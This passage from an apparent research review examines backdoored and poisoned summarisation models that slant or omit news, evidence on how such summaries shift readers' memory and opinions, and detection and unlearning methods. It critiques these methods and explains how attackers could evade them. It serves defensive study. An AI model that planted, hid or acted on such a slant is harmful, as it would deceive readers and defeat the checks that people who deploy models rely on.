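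| Change to the opening | BART-Large | GPT-3.5 | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 92.7% | 91.5% | 94.9% |
| Insert a character | 18.8% | 91.4% | 90.4% | 93.1% |
| Replace a word with a synonym | 36.2% | 87.3% | 90.2% | 89.3% |
| Delete a word | 23.2% | 78.5% | 80.1% | 76.0% |
| Replace a word with look-alike characters | 16.3% | 36.6% | 64.7% | 32.9% |
| Paraphrase a sentence | 13.8% | 83.5% | 87.9% | 75.8% |
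| Move a sentence to the end of the article | 20.2% | 28.7% | 34.6% | 16.4% |
| Move the whole article to the end of the pile | 10.9% | 21.7% | 19.0% | 11.9% |

A typing error made BART drop the opening most of the time, but it made almost no difference to the chatbots. Like BART, the chatbots were sensitive to an article's position. When the same article moved from first to last in the input, the chance that the summary included its opening fell from near certain to about one in five or less.

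BART's results are suspiciously large for a change of one character. If the check requires a close match, it would count a sentence as missing even when BART had only corrected the typing error or reworded the sentence. But the summaries probably did change, since deleting a character cut BART's ROUGE-1 quality score on the same articles from 0.325 to 0.172. The chatbots are several generations old, so their figures may not apply to current models.

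These edits make the summariser leave something out, and Thota and Nilizadeh didn't measure how they affect the summary's tone. In their scenario, an attacker plants a fabricated story in several foreign news outlets and wants a fact-checker's summaries to omit it, so that nobody debunks it. A propagandist would want nearly the opposite, a summary that repeats the message. Omission can still slant a summary, as the cheerful summary of the fatal floods showed, but the attacker has to be able to edit the text that contains the bad news.

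The first row of the table is arguably the most useful to a propagandist, because it shows that the opening of the first article reached the summary about nine times in ten without any tampering. A press officer can legally exploit this lead bias by writing a favourable first sentence and putting news of redundancies in the last paragraph. Press officers were probably doing this before summarisation models existed.

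### What training offers the attacker

With most of the easier methods, the attacker needs access to each text or to the service that summarises it. An attacker who builds the slant into the model's weights needs neither once the victim has installed the model. The slant affects summaries of articles the attacker has never seen, including hostile ones not yet written, and it lasts until somebody retrains or replaces the model.

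| Method | Who can use it | Summaries affected | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | The operator of the service | All, or those on a chosen subject | Until the operator changes it |
| Hidden instruction | Anyone whose text the model reads | Those of texts that contain it | As long as the text is in use |
| False web page | Anyone who can publish | Answers that draw on the page | As long as the search tool picks the page |
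| Edited opening | Anyone who can edit the article | Those of the edited article | As long as the article is in use |
| Slant through training | A supplier of data or models, or the operator | Those of any text with the trigger, or of all texts | Until someone retrains or replaces the model |

An operator can slant summaries by instructing the model to do so, so training the slant in adds little except secrecy. A written instruction can leak, and an employee who reads it will know what it is for. Suppliers therefore have the most to gain from training, because they can't control the instructions but can influence the data or the weights. However, further training on clean data by the victim can remove most of the slant.

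*Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) shows how training can affect answers to questions that don't raise the subject. Models were trained on misleading posts about arson arrests during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, then asked for accounts of the fires, using 12 prompts on each of three training runs. In 15 of 36 answers, the models asserted that there had been arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral posts and 3 of 36 after training on corrected ones. The ten prompts that didn't mention arson led to the assertion in 13 of 30 answers (43%), compared with 2 of 6 for the two prompts that did.

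The story of the arrests lasted better than the specific number in the posts, 183, but the number hardly matters to someone who wants to create an impression. The results varied a lot between training runs, however, with 5, 2 and 8 of 12 answers asserting arrests. The models were also writing from memory, without an article. A summariser given an article that names another cause for the fires might well follow the article.

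### Do readers remember the false version?

Studies of memory have mostly tested false facts, which a slanted summary need not contain. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an American experiment in which a chatbot introduced small errors into its conversations with people. The participants formed more false memories and remembered less of the correct information.

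Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) used a more realistic setting in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, since some police forces now have AI draft their incident reports. They gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident, and a day later tested how an AI-generated report affected their memory of it. As the same group explains in *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), errors in the report could distort people's memory of the incident and their view of it. People who have already read an accurate account can therefore still be misled, though two safeguards, one of which was to review the report actively, gave partial protection.

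These results apply to spun summaries that invent things, such as the one with the £1.5 billion tyre company, but not to summaries that are accurate but one-sided. In two experiments, *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) found that people remembered more facts from AI-written summaries of historical events than from an expert's blog posts or Wikipedia articles, even when the summaries had a political bias. A reader who remembers a biased summary well has no particular reason to distrust it.

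### Do readers change their minds?

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative experiment on opinion. The researchers showed 2,004 people mock search results pages on four debated health issues. Each page had an AI summary stressing the benefits, one stressing the harms, or no summary. The researchers registered their main hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

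The table shows the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers normally differ. Positive numbers mean a more favourable answer than without a summary.

| What people were asked about | Summary stressing benefits | Summary stressing harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | +0.25 | −0.27 |
| What they intended to do | +0.09 (no clear effect) | −0.21 |
| Support for related policies | +0.04 (no clear effect) | −0.23 |

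An effect of 0.25 is modest. If we picked at random one person who had seen the favourable summary and one who had seen none, the first would have the more favourable attitude about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the summary had no effect. Unfavourable summaries affected attitudes, intentions and policy support, while favourable ones clearly affected only attitudes. Xu and colleagues tested the difference between the two directly and found that it could have been due to chance, so these results don't establish that negative slant is more powerful.

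Summaries affected attitudes more at the top of the page than in the middle, though when each type was considered separately, this was clear only for the harm-framed summary. Placement had no clear effect on intentions or policy support. Favourable summaries worked better on people who trusted AI more and on people who knew less about the issue. The latter would suit an attacker promoting a new product, since hardly anybody has an opinion about it yet.

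Readers may also never see what a summary left out. *First Impressions* (2026), a paper on AI summaries in online shopping, cites research in which people who saw an AI summary were less likely to click the links below it. It also cites a study in which AI summaries of social media discussions made people think that polarised threads were balanced.

An ordinary summariser can slant its summaries without anyone intending it. *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, from the University of California San Diego, reports that customers were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. It attributes this to the positive framing that language models add, but the summaries and reviews also differ in length and style, so framing may not explain all of it. In news, the slant can be harmless or even welcome. *AI-Powered Browsers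 Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found less political bias and less negative emotion in the summaries than in the articles.

No one has tested how readers react to summaries from a spun model, but the figures from Xu and colleagues allow a rough estimate. Attitudes differed by about 0.52 standard deviations between people who saw the favourable summary and people who saw the unfavourable one. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's main attack turned about 24 in every 100 summaries positive. If each of these moved its reader by the full 0.52, the average shift over all articles with the trigger would be about 0.12 standard deviations, and the 57% in the comparison above would become 53 or 54%. The effect of a single summary could easily be smaller, because a cheerful tone persuades less than an argument for one side. The effect could be larger for someone who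 reads slanted summaries about the same company every day for a year, but none of these experiments tested that.

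## Can a slanted model be detected from its behaviour or its weights?

A company that has downloaded a summariser can run it on any article and examine its weights, but it is hard to know what to look for. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov explain that older backdoor detectors, built for image classifiers, assume that every input has one correct label that is easy to establish, and that a backdoored model changes that label when the trigger is present. Neural Cleanse, a well-known example, searches for a small change that makes a classifier give the same label to every input.

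A summariser has no such label, so a program can't simply mark "A badass lion has escaped" as wrong. The defender may not know the meta-task either, so running a sentiment classifier over the summaries could miss a model slanted towards insults or towards supporting some hypothesis. But the defender can check whether the model reacts much more strongly to one name than to others.

### Swapping in names

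Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's test does this without access to the weights. They had in mind the summarising and translating bots on Twitter and Reddit, which anyone can send text to. The test goes like this:

1. The suspect model summarises a set of test articles.
2. The defender inserts a candidate name into each article, and the model summarises them again.
3. A separate model turns every summary into a single embedding that reflects its meaning.
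4. The defender measures the distance between the two embeddings for each article and averages the distances.
5. The defender repeats this for every name on a list and looks for names with an unusually large average.

An inserted name will change some summaries even in a clean model, if only because the name turns up in them. The test therefore compares the names with each other. For a name with average distance $x$, the anomaly index is

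$$\frac{x - M}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

where $M$ is the median of all the names' averages. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median of how far the names' averages lie from $M$. The factor 1.4826 puts the MAD on the same scale as a standard deviation when the values follow a bell curve. A name with an index above 2.24 is suspicious, and a model with a suspicious name counts as spun. (The paper calls $x$ a Euclidean distance in one sentence and a cosine similarity in another. The formula only flags large values, so it has to be a distance.)

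Suppose the averages for seven names are 0.30, 0.31, 0.33, 0.34, 0.36, 0.39 and 0.48. The median is 0.34. The averages differ from it by 0.04, 0.03, 0.01, 0, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.14, and the median of those differences is 0.03. The last name has an index of 0.14 / (1.4826 × 0.03), or 3.1, so the test flags it. The name with an average of 0.39 has an index of 1.1 and passes.

A test based on the mean and standard deviation would have missed the trigger. The seven numbers have a mean of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.06, so the last name is only about two standard deviations above the mean. The trigger's own value raises both figures, which makes it look less extreme, whereas a single extreme value hardly affects a median.

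### The trial with forty companies

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried this on three models with different meta-tasks and the trigger "Twitter". Their list was the 40 Fortune 500 companies whose names are a single token for BART. The test correctly picked out "Twitter" and identified the models as spun. "Facebook" also had a high index, probably because the model represents the two names as similar in meaning.

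This is encouraging, but the trigger, "Twitter", was on the list from the start and was one of the strong triggers in the earlier experiments. Nobody has published a result for a weak trigger such as "United Nations".

False alarms could be a problem too. If the values follow a bell curve, a harmless name exceeds the threshold of 2.24 about 1.25% of the time, so with 40 harmless names, the chance that at least one exceeds it is about 40%. The threshold only sets this false alarm rate, although the paper describes it as a 97.5% probability that the name is an outlier. Real distances may not follow a bell curve, but a defender who rejected every model with a flagged name could reject many clean ones. It would be more sensible to treat a flag as a reason to read the summaries, which somebody has to do anyway because the index doesn't show in which direction they changed.

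The computation grows with the number of candidate names, because each one requires summarising the whole test set. With XSum's 11,332 test articles, testing 40 names requires about 453,000 summaries, and testing 10,000 would require about 113 million. A few hundred articles per name would probably be enough to catch a strong slant, though the paper reports no test of this.

The defender's list of names to test matters more than computing power. A test can't flag a trigger that isn't on the list, unless a related name gives it away, as "Facebook" might have done. A bank that wants summaries of financial news can list its own clients and competitors, but a newspaper would have to list everyone who might be in the news, including people who are still unknown. The attacker can also make the list much longer by choosing a trigger that requires two names in the same article, since 40 names form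 780 pairs.

### How an attacker could avoid the test

The test measures how much the trigger changes the summary, so an attacker can train the model to keep that change small. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's training loss already contains a term that does this by rewarding an ordinary summary when the trigger is present. They argue that strengthening this term would defeat the test but also weaken the slant.

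Their table of settings only partly supports this. As before, $a$ is the share of the weight given to summarising, and a larger $c$ weakens the compensating terms.

| $a$ | $c$ | Positive, no trigger | Positive, with trigger | Difference | ROUGE-1, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4 | 41.2% | 41.9% | 0.7 | 41.8 |
| 0.99 | 8 | 41.1% | 45.3% | 4.2 | 41.4 |
| 0.99 | 16 | 41.1% | 72.5% | 31.4 | 38.7 |
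| automatic | 4 | 40.3% | 65.3% | 25.0 | 40.2 |
| automatic | 2 | 32.8% | 55.5% | 22.7 | 40.9 |
| automatic | 1 | 21.7% | 43.1% | 21.4 | 41.7 |

With $a$ at 0.99, the trade-off holds as described, since the model with almost no difference for the test to detect also has almost no slant. In the automatic runs, stronger compensating terms removed most of the slant but left a difference of more than 21 points, because they also made the summaries of ordinary articles gloomier. The test would probably still catch such a model, even though it is of almost no use to the attacker.

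None of this shows how much slant an attacker could add without being detected, since Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov didn't run the detector on these models. A slant of five points might well go unnoticed, and it might be worth adding to a news service with millions of readers. A sentence's embedding reflects its topic as well as its tone, so an attacker who changed only one adjective might change the embedding very little.

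### Detecting poison without a trigger

When a model is poisoned without a trigger, testers have no trigger name to insert. In their June 2026 experiments, Thota and Nilizadeh found that detectors that look for triggers, such as Neural Cleanse, caught fewer than 4% of the models poisoned this way. They propose a score called SAP (sensitivity to adversarial perturbations) instead. They reason that poisoning strengthens a summariser's lead bias, its reliance on the opening of a text, so small edits to the opening should affect a poisoned model more than a clean one.

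The defender makes eleven kinds of edit, one at a time, from typing errors to moving an article to the end of the pile. After each edit, the defender checks how often the summary leaves the opening out. If $E_{original}$ is the share of summaries that omit it before any editing and $E_{edited}$ the share afterwards, then

$$\text{SAP} = \frac{E_{edited} - E_{original}}{E_{original}}$$

A model that omits the opening 20% of the time before the edits and 80% of the time after them has a SAP of 3.

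Thota and Nilizadeh compared SAP with two other methods, perplexity sensitivity and CLIBE. Perplexity sensitivity uses the same kind of formula as SAP, but measures how much the edits raise the model's perplexity. CLIBE is normally used to detect compromised models by disturbing their weights. Thota and Nilizadeh disturbed the weights of a sentiment or toxicity classifier applied to the summaries, rather than the summariser's own weights. This changes the method considerably, so the result isn't a fair test of the original CLIBE.

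The ranges in the table for poisoned models run from the least to the most heavily poisoned. The last column is the gap between clean and poisoned models divided by the standard deviation of the clean ones.

| Method | Clean models (standard deviation) | Poisoned models | Threshold | Poisoned models detected | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAP | 3.0 (1.5) | 8.2 to 10.9 | 7.5 | all | 3.5 to 5.3 |
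| CLIBE, adapted | 0.42 (0.11) | 0.71 to 0.88 | 0.60 | 70–82% | 2.6 to 4.2 |
| Perplexity sensitivity | 0.03 (0.015) | 0.06 to 0.09 | 0.05 | 55–68% | 2.0 to 4.0 |

The paper compares the raw gaps, which are 5.2 to 7.9 points for SAP and 0.28 to 0.46 for CLIBE. The methods use different scales, so the more than tenfold difference overstates SAP's advantage. SAP's gap is still the largest when measured in standard deviations, but by a much smaller margin.

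### Is the separation really perfect?

Thota and Nilizadeh report that SAP separated clean from poisoned models completely, with no false alarms. There are several reasons to doubt this.

The decision rule flags a model whose score is at least two standard deviations above the clean average, which is 3.0 + 2 × 1.5, or 6.0, but the experiments used a threshold of 7.5. The reported 95th percentile of the clean scores is also about 6.0, so the published rule would have flagged roughly one clean model in twenty. The lack of false alarms therefore depends on using 7.5 instead of 6.0.

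Complete separation of poisoned from clean models is also doubtful because the paper reports average scores for the poisoned models but not their spread. If those scores varied as much as the clean models' scores, an average of 8.2 would leave about a third of the poisoned models below 7.5. For the two groups to separate completely, the poisoned models' scores would have to vary much less.

The poisoned models' scores are hard to explain because the formula limits how high SAP can go. $E_{edited}$ can't exceed 100%, so SAP can't exceed $1/E_{original} - 1$. A score of 8.2 is possible only if the model omits the opening of an unedited article less than 11% of the time, and a score of 10.9 only if it does so less than 8.5% of the time.

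Thota and Nilizadeh's 2024 study contains enough figures to calculate SAP for some unpoisoned models. The third column below is the average over the eleven edits:

| Unpoisoned model and dataset | Omits the opening, unedited | Omits it after edits | SAP | Highest possible SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, MultiNews | 12.6% | 80.9% | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| T5, MultiNews | 17.4% | 77.6% | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Pegasus, MultiNews | 17.3% | 77.8% | 3.5 | 4.8 |
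| BART, Multi-XScience | 26.8% | 80.9% | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| T5, Multi-XScience | 30.8% | 78.0% | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Pegasus, Multi-XScience | 28.5% | 80.2% | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, MultiNews | 5.1% | 37.0% | 6.3 | 18.7 |

The first six rows have an average SAP of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The 2026 paper reports the same values for its clean models, although it describes a larger set of nine models and six datasets. None of the six could reach 7.5, even if the edits removed the opening from every summary. The detector could catch a poisoned version of T5 on scientific abstracts only if the poisoning cut the model's omissions from 30.8% to below 12%.

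That is possible. Poisoned summarisers copy more from the source, so they may include the opening more often. A few models with very low omission rates can also raise the average, since dividing by a small number gives a large result. But then many of the other poisoned models would have to be below the threshold. The poisoned models' omission rates would settle this, but the paper doesn't report them.

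The Gemini row shows a more basic problem with the score. The edits disturbed Gemini far less than they disturbed BART, yet Gemini has the higher SAP because it hardly ever omitted the opening to begin with. Its score of 6.3 would also have failed the published rule. So a high SAP may only mean that a model reliably includes the first sentence, which many users would want from a news summariser.

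Thota and Nilizadeh also tested whether an attacker who knows about SAP can avoid it. The average score was 8.1 when they spread the poison over examples with high, medium and low influence, and 8.2 when they edited the middle and end of the articles instead of the opening. Both scores are above the threshold. The second result weakens the explanation behind SAP, because if edits anywhere in the text have about the same effect, the poisoned models' problem can't be mainly a heavier reliance on the opening. The paper's introduction gives a detection rate of 95–98% under such attacks, so SAP apparently missed a few models.

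SAP could still be useful. Poisoned models may well be more fragile, and a check that needs no training data would be valuable. The claim of perfect detection needs to be backed by the individual scores and an independent test.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, July 2026) is the most realistic test of trigger hunting so far. The team built roughly 800 backdoored models from six chatbot models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Some of the backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests or label dangerous messages as safe. Others made its answers strongly negative, either about everything or about one person.

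The defender in this benchmark has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but doesn't have the training data and doesn't know the trigger or whether one exists. The defender also has no trusted clean copy of the model, which rules out a defence like CleanGen.

The simplest method worked best. Hughes and colleagues added the real trigger to about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each of these candidates into about 150 test prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the feared behaviour appeared. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. By chance, it would rank first about once in 24,000 tries.

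This is a good result, but the task was easier than the one a real defender would face. The researchers put the trigger on the list of candidates and inserted each candidate where the attacker had placed the trigger in the prompt. In many of the models the trigger was the single token "pls", which a defender could find by trying the whole vocabulary, but no defender could try every five-word phrase. Even the researchers' search took about 3.6 million prompts per model.

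Some of the failures came from models that misbehaved whatever the input was. In one version of Qwen3-4B, 97% of the random tokens made the model call a harmful message safe, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. In another, where the behaviour of concern was complying with harmful requests, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model so easily made to misbehave is suspicious in itself, even if nobody can identify the trigger.

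They also tried three gradient-based search methods, and none found a planted trigger. The best-known, greedy coordinate gradient, starts with a short string of tokens, uses gradients to estimate which replacements might help, tests those and keeps the best. Here it searched for a five-token string that would make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". Many strings, known as jailbreaks, can do this to many models, with or without a backdoor. Nothing in the search favours the attacker's string over the others, so it found general-purpose jailbreaks instead.

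A gradient search for slant would probably have the same problem. A search for strings that make summaries more positive could find one that amounts to "be cheerful", which would work on any model that follows instructions. Finding it wouldn't show that anybody had tampered with the model.

### Looking inside the weights

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues turned to the weights. They started with a number $B$, read from inside the network, that shows how active a behaviour such as refusing is. They then measured how strongly the input affects the slopes of $B$ with respect to the weights:

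$$\mathbf{M} = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta\, \partial x}, \qquad \rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $x$ is the input and $\sigma_1$ is the largest factor by which $\mathbf{M}$ can stretch a small change in the input. The ratio $\rho$ compares the prompt with and without candidate $c$. A low ratio means the candidate has largely disconnected the behaviour from the weights that normally control it.

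Planted triggers tended to have low ratios, unlike most of the other strings that produced the behaviour. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and retained nearly all the triggers, but the paper's description of the method sets the limit at 0.70. A defender has to choose the limit before knowing which candidates are triggers, so it would help to know how many triggers the 0.70 limit would have lost. The published chart also averages the triggers across attacks, which makes it hard to tell how well the filter works for slant alone.

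Another experiment suggests that slant is hard to locate in the weights. Hughes and colleagues deleted parts of the models to see whether the backdoor would disappear before the general abilities did. Removing half of the attention heads (components that relate words in a text to each other) cut compliance with harmful requests from about 21% to 10%, while the models kept about three quarters of their score on a knowledge test. Removing half of the heads or layers reduced the negative slant from 46% to about 26%, but it also substantially lowered the knowledge score. With 90% of the weights removed, the models retained no knowledge, but 61–81% of their answers were still negative. The slant seems to be spread through the network at least as widely as everything else the model has learned.

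Attackers can also train a model to keep its internal numbers close to those of the original whenever the trigger is absent. This worked for slant in most of the smaller models, which gave negative answers about 68% of the time with the trigger and 3% without it. It mostly failed when the backdoor was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, and it ruined the models with eight billion weights. Hughes and colleagues measured whether the backdoor survived but did not test it against a detector, so any benefit to the attacker is still a guess.

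The backdoored models scored within about 2.5 points of matched clean models on most tests of general ability. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, they unexpectedly scored up to 10 points higher. TruthfulQA is easy to run, but a defender would need a matched clean model to know what score to expect, and the defender in this backdoor benchmark doesn't have one.

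### When the trigger is a person

The attack most like a spun summariser is triggered by a topic rather than a special word. Hughes and colleagues trained models to be negative about Elon Musk whenever he was the subject, and to write normally about everyone else. The training questions covered him from eight angles, including history, comparisons and requests for recommendations. The table shows how often the answers were negative when the strongest backdoor of each kind was active. Without the trigger, none of the figures was above 3%.

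| Model | Negative after a trigger word or phrase | Negative about Musk |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 83% | 95% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 85% | 63% |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 5% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 71% | 97% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 75% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 8% | 100% |

The attack that slants a model against a particular person worked on every model, including the two on which the ordinary trigger failed. Hughes and colleagues call it the stealthiest attack in their benchmark, because a defender can't find it by searching through tokens without already suspecting who the target is. If the defender does suspect someone, asking the model about that person is enough to reveal the slant.

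A list of names, as in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's test, is therefore a better starting point than a list of tokens when testing for this kind of attack. There are many names, but far fewer than there are possible phrases, and an attacker who wants to influence opinion will usually pick somebody prominent or rich.

The list may not need to contain the exact name. In one of the ToxScreen models, various phrases for Joe Biden unlocked harmful answers, and phrases for Donald Trump and Barack Obama also did so up to 97% of the time. Similarly, "Facebook" had an effect alongside "Twitter". But a defender can't count on this, because the negative slant that Yan and colleagues planted in Alpaca hardly spread from Biden to other politicians. If a trigger does spread, a list of only similar names could hide it, because the median would rise too.

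### Comparing a model with its peers

A defender can also compare the suspect model with other models. *Propaganda AI* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit called RAVEN that looks for questions on which a model always gives the same answer but most other models disagree.

They chose twelve sensitive topics, such as vaccination, immigration and Tesla, and wrote 30 questions about each. Five models answered every question six times. GPT-4o-mini then sorted the six answers into groups with the same meaning, putting two answers together only if each implied the other. If $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$, the semantic entropy is

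$$-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The consistency measure is 0 if all six answers mean the same and 0.45 if one differs from the other five. Min and colleagues set the limit at 0.3, so in practice all six have to mean the same. At least 60% of the other models, which means three of the four, also have to disagree with the model. A suspicion score from 0 to 100 then combines the two measures, weighting consistency at 40% and disagreement at 60%.

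To check that the audit can find a planted slant, the researchers fine-tuned four models on 100 hostile answers about a celebrity and 100 balanced answers about other subjects. On a scale from 1 to 5, the sentiment of Mistral's answers averaged about 2.0 for the celebrity and 3.8 for other topics. The audit flagged 71% to 100% of the questions about the celebrity, depending on the model. The result was similar for a Llama model when only a quarter of the training examples were hostile.

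The audit also found suspicious answers from the five ordinary models, on nine of the twelve topics. Only twelve of the 1,800 combinations of model and question scored 85 or more, but four of the five models had at least one. Mistral's answers denied that there were any philosophical arguments for being uncertain about vaccination, while the other four models each offered some. Its answers were also consistently positive about how Tesla had handled the safety of its Autopilot system, while other models mentioned a lack of transparency.

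Min and colleagues tested the method only on questions and answers, and it would need some changes to work on summaries. Two accurate summaries of the same article often don't imply each other, because they include different facts, so a clean summariser might look inconsistent and a slanted one might look no more unusual than the others. The comparison also fails if all the models have learned the same slant from the same web pages. The audit, like the name test, covers only the subjects on its list.

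### Planted slant and ordinary bias

In *Propaganda AI*, the suspicion score alone could not distinguish a planted slant against a celebrity, Entity-X, from one the model already had. Before any tampering, Llama 3.1 consistently answered one question about Entity-X negatively, and its suspicion score on that question was 85. After the researchers planted a hostile slant in the same model, its flagged answers about Entity-X scored 87.5 on average.

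The number of flags is more revealing. The ordinary model had one high-scoring flag on that topic, while the altered model had them on 71% of the questions. However, 71% of 30 is not a whole number, so the two counts may not be strictly comparable. A slant that appears in nearly every answer about one person but not in answers about similar people is more likely to be deliberate than an odd opinion on a single question. But a cautious attacker can plant a weaker slant, and ordinary training data can be very one-sided about a person who is in the news for one scandal.

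Min and colleagues do not try to judge intent in their audit. They treat a flag as a reason to investigate, and say that telling manipulation from harmless bias would take independent evidence, such as records of the training data and fine-tuning, or an explanation of what happens inside the model. This seems right, because if a biased news archive and an attacker produced the same weights, no test of the model could show which was responsible.

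A developer who has several versions of a model can test each one to find out when the slant appeared. Suppose a firm runs the name test on a downloaded BART model before and after fine-tuning it on a purchased dataset, and one company's name stands out only in the second test. The slant then almost certainly came from the fine-tuning, so the firm knows to check that dataset's articles and summaries. These may have been planted, or they may be a fair sample of a trade press that depends on the company's advertising. Either way, the firm has good reason not to use the summariser. It needs to know which happened only if it wants to blame the supplier or decide whether to trust the supplier's other data.

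## Can poisoned examples be filtered out, or their effect undone?

A firm that has traced a slant to a dataset it bought can read the examples, unlike someone who only downloaded a finished model. It can remove the bad examples and retrain, or try to reverse their effect on the existing model. Thota and Nilizadeh describe a procedure for summarisers that finds suspicious examples and makes the model unlearn them. *Delta-Influence* (2024) had already combined influence functions with unlearning for image classifiers.

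### Ranking the examples

The defender first fine-tunes a summariser on the suspect dataset, so that any poison takes effect. A program then computes each training example's average influence score on 1,000 clean article-summary pairs, ranks the examples by absolute score, and keeps the top 20%.

The reasoning is that a clean example mostly agrees with thousands of others, so it changes the weights very little. A poisoned example, such as a grim article paired with a cheerful summary, conflicts with them, so the model has to change more to fit it.

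The defender needs some clean examples. Thota and Nilizadeh suggest that a defender without any could use examples with low influence, but this is circular, because computing influence requires clean examples. A firm would do better to have its own staff write some summaries.

### Checking the candidates

The top 20% contains many harmless examples, so the defender runs four checks on it. One failed check is enough to flag an example.

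| Kind of poison | What the program examines | When it flags the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed sentiment | Tone of the article and of the summary | One is positive and the other negative |
| Toxicity | The summary, with a safety classifier | The classifier finds harmful content |
| Changed fact | How well the article supports the summary | The support score is below a limit |
| Biased portrayal | Hostile descriptions near each group of people | The counts for two groups differ too much |

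These checks suit the four planted kinds of poison, but they have gaps. The sentiment check doesn't flag a neutral article with a positive summary, which is how spin on ordinary business news would look. The factual check relies on honest summaries sticking to the article. Most of the journalists' summaries in XSum, a dataset Thota and Nilizadeh didn't use, don't stick to the article, so the check could flag many clean examples.

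The bias check compares the groups within one summary. As the formula stands, a summary that mentions only a female chief executive and describes her as emotional scores zero, because there is no other group to compare her with.

### How much of the poison does the filter find?

Thota and Nilizadeh report a recall (the share of poisoned examples found) of 93% for BART with reversed sentiment. But the filter only checks the top 20% of the ranking, which contained 86% of the poisoned examples, so the 93% probably refers to the poison among those candidates. If so, the whole procedure finds about 80% of the poisoned examples (93% of 86%).

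The same calculation for the model with the highest scores and the one with the lowest gives:

| Kind of poison | BART: in the top 20% | BART: stated recall | BART: found overall | Vicuna: found overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed sentiment | 86% | 93% | 80% | 70% |
| Toxicity | 83% | 94% | 78% | 68% |
| Changed fact | 81% | 90% | 73% | 64% |
| Biased portrayal | 78% | 88% | 69% | 60% |

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples, of which 1,000 are poisoned by reversing their sentiment. With BART's figures, 860 of the poisoned examples are among the 2,000 candidates, and the checks flag 800 of those. At the stated precision of 95%, the checks also flag about 42 clean examples. Removing everything flagged therefore loses few clean examples but leaves 200 poisoned ones.

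This is still a good result, since a random fifth of the data would contain only about 200 of the 1,000. It is also better than Li and colleagues' tests would suggest, because the same influence method did no better than chance there at finding harmful examples in some large datasets. The method may have succeeded partly because the attack had picked influential examples to poison.

The filter's cut is fixed at the top 20% of examples, so it can't catch all the poison when more than 20% of the dataset is poisoned. If half of the dataset is poisoned, it can catch at most 40% of the poison. In the dataset that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov poisoned to slant summaries about one name, 28% of the examples were planted, so the limit would be 71%. Those examples might not even rank highly, because they mainly affect articles that contain the name, and the clean articles used for scoring would rarely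 mention it. Counting how often each name appears would find this poison much faster.

### Training in reverse

For the flagged examples, Thota and Nilizadeh move the weights in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha \sum_{i} \nabla L(D_i, s_i; \theta_t)$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $\alpha$ is a small step size, and the sum runs over a batch of flagged articles $D_i$ with their summaries $s_i$. This is gradient ascent, which makes the words of the poisoned summaries less probable.

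The poisoned model that called the earthquake in Turkey "minor" might give that word a probability of 50%, "devastating" 40% and "large" 10%. Gradient ascent on the flagged summary, which contains "minor", lowers that word's logit by 0.5 with a step size of 1, and raises the logits of "devastating" and "large" by 0.4 and 0.1. The probabilities become 30%, 59% and 11%. Most of the lost probability goes to the most likely of the other words. Here that is the correct word, "devastating", even though the procedure never uses a correct summary.

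Gradient ascent pushes a word down harder as the word becomes less likely. When "minor" is down to 1%, each step still lowers its logit by 0.99, so the training has no natural end and eventually damages the model. Ascent also pushes down the correct words in a poisoned summary. If the summary says an earthquake hit western Turkey when it hit central Turkey, ascent pushes down perhaps twenty correct words along with the wrong one.

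Thota and Nilizadeh therefore stop early. After every ten steps, they measure ROUGE-1 on 500 clean examples, and if it has fallen below 95% of its original value, they go back to the previous saved version. They also allow at most 50 steps of 16 examples each, so the procedure uses at most 800 of the roughly 1,000 flagged examples.

### Does the model recover?

The experiments compared this method with five others on nine models and six datasets, with 10% of the examples poisoned. Recovery is the percentage of cases in which the model no longer shows the attacker's behaviour.

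| Method | Recovery | Change in ROUGE-1 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the flagged examples and retrain | 100% | 0.000 | 18 |
| Gradient ascent | 85.3% | −0.004 | 14 |
| SISA: train on ten separate parts, retrain the affected ones | 76.1% | −0.010 | 22 |
| Delete the neurons most active on the poison | 70.0% | −0.017 | 8 |
| Gradient ascent, with a different influence estimate (TracIn) | 68.0% | −0.012 | 35 |
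| Train so that no single example has much effect | 59.0% | −0.013 | 25 |

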